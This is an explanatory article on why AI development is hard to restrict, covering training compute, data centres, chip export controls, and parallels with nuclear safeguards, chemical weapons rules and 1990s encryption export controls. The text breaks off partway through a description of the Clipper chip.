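# Why AI Development Is Hard to Restrict: General-Purpose Computing, Software and Enforcement

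## What AI training needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of computer systems that do tasks people usually think require intelligence. Most current systems are neural networks, which are mathematical models with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training is the computation that sets those parameters from data. The resulting values, called weights, form the working model when combined with a short program, and a developer can store them as an ordinary file.

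Restricting AI development means stopping or limiting the computation someone would use to train a model, or keeping the trained model's file from them. Governments have long restricted dangerous technologies, and most of these restrictions depend on some object that is hard to get. Whether AI training requires such an object depends partly on the mathematics involved and partly on the machines that carry it out.

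### One machine, any program

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He proved that a single machine of this type can do the work of all the others by reading a description of another machine's rules and carrying them out. Engineers turned the idea into hardware in the late 1940s by keeping the program in the same memory as the data. The owner of a stored-program computer can give it a new job by loading a different program into memory, without rewiring it.

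A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so its maker does not decide what its owner does with it. Turing's result assumes enough time and memory, and much AI policy depends on that assumption. A slow computer reaches the same answer as a fast one, but later. An extreme example, listed in Gwern Branwen's *'AI hardware' directory*, is *Soulplayer-C64* (2026) by the programmer gizmo64k. It is a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and it runs on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. It has 25,000 parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta published in 2024, has about 16 million times as many.

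A manufacturer cannot easily build a computer that runs every program except one forbidden kind. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter may still catch particular programs by their typical patterns of activity, but someone who knows how the filter works can rewrite the program to evade it.

### Why a games chip can train a model

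The main processor of an ordinary computer, the CPU, does a few things at a time, quickly. MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* describes the graphics processor, or GPU, as a more specialised chip for images that became important in machine learning because it can do many calculations in parallel. Games needed this ability before machine learning did. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so at 60 frames a second the chip must produce about 500 million pixel colours every second. It can calculate each pixel's colour mostly independently of its neighbours, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work at the same time. To move objects in a scene, the chip multiplies their coordinates by matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

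Neural networks, like computer graphics, rely mostly on matrix multiplication, which consists of many multiplications and additions. Each entry in the resulting matrix is a separate sum. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained their 2012 image-recognition network on two gaming cards in less than a week.

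AI chips and gaming chips have since become somewhat different. An AI chip is a processor built or sold for the parallel arithmetic of AI, most often a data-centre version of the GPU. Compared with a gaming card, it has faster memory, faster links to other chips and circuits for less precise numbers. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Some AI chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, have essentially no graphics ancestry. A regulator can therefore tell a top AI chip from a gaming card fairly well by its specifications, but they don't show what a given multiplication is for.

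Export law calls goods like these "dual-use". The European Union's 2021 regulation defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, and the United States' Export Administration Regulations have a similar definition that also names terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The label does not itself restrict exports, and read literally it covers lorries and all general-purpose computers. Regulators therefore keep lists of items with technical parameters, and an exporter needs a licence if an item's performance exceeds the listed value, or if the authorities have singled out the buyer or end use. Both systems exempt most published information. For computers, the listed value has usually been a measure of speed, so regulators have to choose a cutoff among machines that differ only in degree.

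President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI extended the term "dual-use" to models. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, and it set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses the same number.

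### One training step

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training improves these probabilities in small steps, each with the same four parts.

The program takes a stretch of text from the training data, splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a list of several thousand numbers. It multiplies these lists by a matrix of weights, applies a simple fixed function to the result, and repeats these steps with new matrices through dozens of layers. In a transformer, some of the multiplications mix the numbers for one token with those for earlier tokens, so that the context affects the result. Finally, the program produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

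Then the program measures the error. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to supply it. The usual measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and zero for 1.

Next, the program computes the gradient, a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose a little. The program finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers by applying the chain rule of calculus, a procedure called backpropagation. Finally, it moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

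A model with a single weight, w, shows how training works. The model multiplies its input by w, which starts at 1. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 3)² = 1. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 3) × 2 = −4, so raising w will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2. The output rises to 2.4 and the error falls to 0.36. A large training run adjusts hundreds of billions of weights together in this way, using batches of millions of tokens, and repeats the step hundreds of thousands of times or more.

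Almost none of this is secret. The chain rule is first-year calculus, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published gradient descent in 1847, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986, and researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. PyTorch, from Meta, and JAX, from Google, are free programs that compute gradients automatically, so a student can write the whole step in half a dozen lines. The companies at the frontier do keep secret how they choose and clean their data, which settings keep a large run stable, how they keep tens of thousands of chips busy, and much of the further training, such as training with human feedback, that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

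Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. It needs only the forward multiplications, since there is no error to measure and no weight to change. It runs on the same kinds of chips as training, so a machine bought to run models for customers can usually train models too.

### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, or the hardware that supplies it. The unit for training is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. A widely used rule of thumb puts the total at

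training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight per token in a training step. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size, one to compute the slopes of the weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer, which adds 4. Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes about a third as much computation per token.

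Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the total Meta reported. The rule is less exact for very long texts because it ignores part of the computation they require. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights on each token, the parameter count must include only the weights in use.

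Assuming a good gaming card performs 6 × 10^13 useful operations a second, a single card would take 1.7 × 10^12 seconds, or about 53,000 years, to reach the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training runs vary widely in size. Epoch AI lists a 2010 image network from the University of Montreal at 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of the longer study by Sastry and colleagues. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26.

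| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, Montreal, 2010 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 6 seconds |
| AlphaFold 2 | under 10^23 | under 53 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 20,000 years |
| Threshold in the 2023 order | 10^26 | 53,000 years |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 260,000 years |

The times come from arithmetic alone and make the card look more capable than it is, because its memory could not hold the larger models. Slower training can partly overcome that obstacle. Branwen's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists *MegaTrain* (2026), by Yuan and colleagues, on training models of more than 100 billion parameters with one GPU. Time is the harder limit. Chips and methods keep improving, so a run that lasts for years is overtaken by one that started later, and Epoch AI notes that developers who cannot lengthen their runs any further can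 train on more chips instead. Doing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 190,000 of these gaming cards working together with no loss of efficiency. The actual loss would be large, because the machines have to exchange results throughout the run. Developers therefore gather the chips in large data centres to reduce communication overhead, as Sastry and colleagues describe.

In the table, AlphaFold 2's compute is at least a thousand times below the threshold, yet Heim and colleagues call its performance at protein folding superhuman. They use this example to argue that limiting compute is the wrong way to restrict specialised models with dangerous abilities, since any limit low enough to stop them would also stop many harmless ones.

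### What a government could withhold

Training an AI model requires methods (algorithms and code), data, compute, and people who know how to combine them. The training produces the model's weights. For each of these, a would-be regulator needs to know whether others can copy it at no cost, whether an outsider can see it, and whether anyone can take it away.

| | Can others copy it at no cost? | Can outsiders see it? | Can anyone take it away? |
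|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Yes | No | Not after publication |
| Data | Yes | Rarely | Private collections only |
| Compute | No | Yes, at large scale | Yes |
| Skilled people | No | Partly, through jobs and papers | Partly; they keep what they know |
| Weights | Yes | No | Only while they stay private |

Training data is easy to store, despite its volume. At roughly four bytes a token, the 15.6 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.1 405B would fit on a handful of large hard drives. Collecting, cleaning and labelling text is expensive, and companies can keep the resulting dataset private, but copying it costs almost nothing. Model weights also cost almost nothing to copy, which is why publishing them is so hard to undo.

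AI training also needs skilled people, whom policy discussions tend to overlook. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, so the advance came from what they knew and tried. A government can refuse a visa or bar its citizens from working for a foreign employer, but it cannot make engineers forget what they know, and others can learn much of it from published papers.

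The remaining input is hardware. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on four properties. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to sell them to a buyer. Their speed and number are quantifiable, and very few firms operate at several steps of their supply chain. The case is strong mainly because the alternatives are weaker. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and Heim and colleagues say that suspicion on this point is healthy. They also expect control through compute to weaken as better algorithms and chips reduce the compute needed for a given ability. In their view, how much that matters depends on whether the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else or in reaching some fixed level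 of ability, since the leaders will still need enormous clusters while a fixed level takes less compute every year.

Training compute is quantifiable, but outsiders may have to estimate it. When a developer publishes neither the parameter count nor the amount of training data, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and the length of the run, or in some cases from benchmark scores. It grades its estimates as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. At a factor of 30, a model estimated at 10^26 FLOP could have used anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI's "training compute" covers only the final run. By its estimate, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although the total including experiments was probably higher.

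### The scale of frontier training

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is probably no longer the maximum, since more capable models have followed it, but Epoch AI has no larger figure for those models.

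AI data centres are easier to measure than AI models. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* names Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest by computing capacity in November 2026. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns it, and its three users include the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, with 946 megawatts for the computers alone and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000. Colossus 2 is second by power, behind a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists that site at about 1,037 megawatts and compares it with the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August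 2024.

If Colossus 2 ran at 40 per cent of its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an ordinary level of efficiency, it could do 10^26 operations in about 32 hours, while the gaming card would take 53,000 years.

A data centre of this size is hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite pictures to follow its construction from February 2025, when the land was being cleared, and counted 121 chillers beside the building that September. It also checked its power estimates against a company filing that gave exact numbers of processors. Epoch AI judges that its power estimates for data centres are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time, which is far better than its estimates for many models. But satellite pictures do not show what a data centre is computing, and Epoch AI warns that a site may not be devoted to a single training run.

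Sites below 100 megawatts are also harder to find. Epoch AI's database covered 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. With chips like those in Colossus 2 and the same 40 per cent efficiency, a 100-megawatt site could do 10^26 operations, the threshold lawmakers chose in 2023, in about 12 days. Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody can acquire or use the chips for advanced training inconspicuously, but they were referring to tens of thousands of chips. Their claim still holds for the largest runs, though it is much less certain for a run at the 2023 threshold.

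Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated, though less than the fame of a few AI companies suggests. According to Epoch AI, five large firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 per cent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. But those firms rent much of it out, and Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier model developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the compute running worldwide.

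Anyone with a gaming graphics card can download the standard software and repeat, in seconds, a training run that counted as research in 2010. No authority could withdraw the formulas, the code or the card. A run on the scale of Grok 4 needs a site that costs billions of dollars and chips from a handful of suppliers, and a government that controls those suppliers can block their sales. Machines and models span a continuous range between these two cases, and any restriction on AI development has to set a threshold somewhere within it.

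## Nuclear weapons and the control of scarce material

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a technology that governments control by restricting a material. The basic physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but building one takes several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and very few organisations can make either. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Writers on AI policy often take nuclear control as a model, with AI chips in place of uranium.

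### Why the material is scarce

A nuclear explosion is a very fast chain reaction in which a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other nuclei. Only certain isotopes (forms of an element that differ in their number of neutrons) can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 is one, but it makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235.

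The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to making uranium for weapons, because uranium's isotopes have such similar chemical and physical properties. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate them, so enrichment plants mostly rely on a mass difference of about 1 per cent. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium compound very fast and draws off gas that contains slightly more uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, a plant needs hundreds or thousands of them in sequence.

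Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and weapons-grade material is typically 90 per cent or more. Reactor fuel is closer to weapons grade than these percentages suggest, because most of the uranium-238 has already been removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4.5 per cent there are about 21, at 60 per cent there is less than one, and at 90 per cent there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. An enrichment plant built to supply power stations could therefore do much of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

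Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It is a different element from uranium, so operators can separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The fuel is so radioactive that they must work behind heavy shielding.

The main difficulty in building the first atomic bombs was producing enriched uranium and plutonium, as the budget of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, shows. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About $1.6 billion of that went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost about $74 million, or 4 per cent. Centrifuges have since made enrichment plants much smaller and reduced their electricity use, and Iran could build one inside a mountain at Fordow.

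### How inspectors keep track of it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, each state declares the type, quantity, location and use of its nuclear material, and the agency independently verifies the declaration.

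The main method resembles a stocktaking. Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, measure what is in them and compare the results with the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Where a plant handles material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, they calculate a balance:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for several bombs. The agency therefore backs up the accounts with other evidence. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens between visits. Inspectors also wipe dust from surfaces, since a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle of uranium. An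 IAEA factsheet from the pandemic gives totals of 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities.

The IAEA plans this work around a unit called the significant quantity, which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

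| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks |
| Plutonium, separated | 8 kg | Days to weeks |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The two numbers together determine how often inspectors should visit so that nobody could remove a significant quantity and convert it before the next check. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect a removal within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter.

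The IAEA's significant quantity differs from a critical mass, and a bomb could contain less. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure. If the agency adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes it as chronically underfunded. The threshold therefore depends partly on what member states will pay for. According to the agency's glossary, absolute assurance is impossible. Safeguards are meant to deter states by making early discovery likely.

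Inspections work alongside export rules. In 1971, a group of treaty members called the Zangger Committee began listing the materials and equipment that a supplier should sell only if the buyer accepts safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has published similar guidelines since 1978, and these now also cover dual-use equipment and software.

### Bomb design was never the main barrier

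In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a small group of physicists to design a nuclear explosive that would matter to a small country's foreign relations. The physicists had recent doctorates, no experience of weapons and no access to secret documents. The project, called the Nth Country Experiment, ended in 1967 after about three person-years of work. According to the partly declassified summary, the laboratory's experts judged the design credible.

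The physicists had advantages that a real newcomer might lack. Laboratory staff calculated the results of experiments that the group described but could not carry out. Nobody built the device, so the experiment tested the group's ability to design it but not the skills needed to make it. The group also never had to obtain plutonium or uranium, the step that had taken most of the Manhattan Project's money.

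In 1979 the American government tried to keep a design idea secret in *United States v. Progressive*. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced it together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information on weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In March Judge Robert Warren barred publication because he feared the article could save a medium-sized country some time, though he thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb needs a large and sophisticated industry.

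The ban lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the ban had been constitutional.

Sastry and colleagues cite research on past weapons programmes, which found that design information is often not enough to produce a bomb. Libya, for example, bought weapon drawings and centrifuge parts on the black market, but gave them up in 2003 and 2004 without having enriched uranium on any useful scale.

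### Where control failed

Iraq had been under full safeguards for almost two decades when the Gulf War of 1991 exposed its secret enrichment programme. The programme used a type of machine that the United States had built in the Second World War and then abandoned, and whose principles were public. Some of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly, but they were checking declared material, as the system required. After this and similar discoveries, the agency set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its guidelines to dual-use equipment in 1992 because Iraq had bought much of what it needed as ordinary industrial goods.

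Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the export rules. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm in a European centrifuge project, and he brought centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. A country with competent engineers can copy such machines. Khan later ran a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. It had workshops and middlemen in several countries, and a factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya. The network lasted until Western governments intercepted a shipment in October 2003.

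Accounting for nuclear material exposed a discrepancy in North Korea, but the agency had no power to act on it. In 1992, inspectors compared samples with the country's first declaration and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two sites that might have settled the matter. It froze its reactor under a deal with the United States in 1994, but expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

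Iran, the current case, held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. If all of this is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. Grossi estimates that it is enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Before the attacks, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran has since kept them away from the bombed sites, and in November 2026 Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that the material had been diverted, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. Iran has also not let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA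 increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Even with these failures, far fewer states have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. Sastry and colleagues partly credit the control system, and note that no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon. But R. Scott Kemp, an expert on centrifuges, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many developing countries could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, so the small number of nuclear states owes more to political choice than to denied equipment. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a government may decide against a bomb partly because it would be slow to build and easy to discover. If Kemp is right, the nuclear record is weaker evidence for restricting AI hardware than it first appears, because most governments and large companies want advanced AI.

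### Comparing AI chips with uranium

Sastry and colleagues set out the analogy in an appendix. Miners and mills produce uranium that a plant then enriches, and chip factories produce processors that a developer then uses to train a model. All these steps are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. They add that the parts do not correspond exactly, because uranium ends up in the weapon while a chip does the processing. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

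Chips are physically easier to track than uranium. An inspector has to weigh and sample uranium in bulk, with the errors described above, but each chip is a single object that can carry a serial number. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a register of chips could borrow the unique identifiers, tamper-proofing and site inspections used in nuclear control.

Chips are much harder to detect in transit than nuclear material. Nuclear material gives off radiation, which border guards can look for and inspectors can match to the exact composition of a sample, while a crate of AI chips emits nothing. The difference is even larger once the chips are running. A particle of uranium enriched to 60 per cent shows that someone has enriched uranium to that level, wherever an inspector finds it. A data centre's heat and electricity use indicate roughly how much computing it is doing, but not what the computing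 is for.

Civilian demand also weakens the analogy. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent. Highly enriched uranium has only a few civilian uses, such as some research reactors, so regulators can restrict it severely with little effect on anyone else. AI chips don't come in separate peaceful and dangerous grades, because the processor that trains a customer-service model can also train a model for designing weapons. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, found that the main multilateral agreements on dual-use goods did not explicitly list advanced AI or the computing hardware behind it. The restrictions in force came from the United States and a few allies.

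AI chips depend on fewer suppliers than dual-use nuclear goods do, which helps governments control them. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, whereas a single company dominates some steps in making AI chips. A few governments could therefore cut off new supplies of chips, which was not possible with the ordinary machine tools that Iraq bought.

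Cutting off supplies has less effect on a buyer who already has the chips. Each bomb uses up its uranium or plutonium, so a state that wants ten bombs needs about ten times as much material as for one. A chip can train one model after another until it wears out or becomes too slow to be worth its electricity. Centrifuges can also be reused, so nuclear analysts calculate a "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state's plants could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. By the same measure, the Colossus 2 data centre could reach the American compute threshold of 2023 in about 32 hours. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used 25 kg as its uranium threshold since its first glossary in 1980, as Edwin Lyman notes in a passage that Moore quotes, and no new idea has made that figure out of date. The models that can be trained with a fixed amount of compute, however, become more capable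 each year as methods improve.

The most serious difference is that an AI model can be copied. Someone who steals 25 kg of highly enriched uranium might be able to make one bomb, but someone who steals a model's weights can make any number of copies and run them with far less compute than training took. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious parallel to this in nuclear proliferation. They warn that published weights would let a person with moderate skill in machine learning bypass the compute needed for training. Leaked weights are a finished product, unlike a leaked bomb design, which is no use without fissile material such as plutonium. However, a leak gives away only one model and not the means of training the next. A state that controlled every large data centre would still have to guard the files, a task of which nuclear inspectors have no experience.

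### Nuclear verification as a model for AI

Several researchers have asked whether nuclear inspection methods would work for an international agreement on AI. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level already managed in nuclear arms control, provided that they prepared in advance. In particular, they would need ways to check what hardware was doing without exposing secrets. Protecting secrets matters more for AI than for uranium because an inspector who examines a training run may see the code, data and weights that a company or an army most wants to protect, while the composition of a fuel rod reveals little.

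*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, described six largely independent layers of checks for sites with thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through protection for whistle-blowers. Several layers make cheating harder because a violator has to defeat all of them. The paper acknowledged that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published the same year by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, was more confident and judged that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology.

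The International Atomic Energy Agency has had decades to refine its seals and cameras, but they are of little use at Iranian sites its inspectors cannot enter. Informants depend less on a government's permission. The United States has offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, as The Business Times reports, and Iran replied that the reward could push the agency's inspectors into spying. An AI agreement that used whistle-blowers to help verify compliance could draw the same complaint.

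### Chemicals with large civilian markets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers materials much more common than enriched uranium. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Toxic chemicals are lawful if their owner intends them for industry, medicine or another permitted use, and if the types and amounts fit that use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects for compliance.

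The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by danger and civilian use. The strictest list covers substances with little or no use outside weapons, and a state may keep only small amounts of them. The loosest covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. A state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical a year, and plants that make more than 200 tonnes are open to routine inspection.

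A rule of this kind may suit AI chips better than the kilogram-by-kilogram accounting used for nuclear material. The Centre for Future Generations argues that treating every chip as dual-use may be an overreaction, since some American universities hold between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for research. It sees the risk in large accumulations and what their owners do with them. The chemical rules already take quantity and use into account, but chips differ from chemicals such as phosgene because better algorithms can get more out of the same number of chips.

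The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked better against declared weapons than against ordinary goods. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns. Chlorine is on none of the convention's three lists of controlled chemicals, because waterworks and factories worldwide depend on it. The convention forbids its use as a weapon, but the investigators could establish the violation only after the attacks.

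## Encryption software under export control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon. *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the United States Munitions List covered cryptographic software along with tanks, body armour and radar systems. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country, but they needed a licence from the State Department to send it abroad.

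An encryption program needs no rare material. A competent programmer can write one from a published description, and any general-purpose computer can run it. The U.S. government still wanted to slow the spread of encryption because its intelligence agencies read other countries' messages. In a statement quoted in the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official warned that encryption could hide the communications of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

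### Key lengths

Most modern ciphers are public procedures in which only the key, a string of binary digits (bits), is secret. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the cipher can still try every key until the message makes sense. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The table shows how long a complete search would take at 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of a machine that campaigners built in 1998.

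| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through the search. The key lengths apply to ciphers in which sender and receiver share one secret key. Public-key systems such as RSA use much longer keys, because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem instead of guessing the key.

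In 1992 the software industry and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed on a faster export procedure for mass-market programs. Products that used either of two specified ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits could leave the Munitions List after a quick review. Products with longer keys generally needed an individual licence, which the government granted more readily for banks and the foreign offices of American companies.

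The government never fully explained in public why it chose 40 bits, but it may have done so because intelligence agencies could break keys of that length quickly. In January 1996 the cryptographer Matt Blaze and six other specialists estimated that an intelligence agency with $300 million of purpose-built chips could find a 40-bit key in 0.0002 seconds and a 56-bit key in 12 seconds. They recommended at least 75 bits for new systems, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

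A 40-bit limit made sense if only governments could search that many keys, but ordinary computers could soon do it too. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with 250 workstations.

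### PGP and the Clipper chip

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. It encrypted email and files on an ordinary personal computer. Other people posted it on computer networks, and copies soon spread abroad. From its second version, in 1992, PGP encrypted each message with a 128-bit key.

Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over a possible breach of the export rules and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then the MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code as a book. The export controls did not cover books, so a buyer could take one abroad, scan the pages and turn the text back into a working program. European volunteers did this with a later version in 1997, scanning more than 6,000 pages and spending over 1,000 hours correcting the errors.

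In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed another approach, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the government decrypt them. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave each to a different agency. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts, reconstruct the permanent key and decrypt the call.

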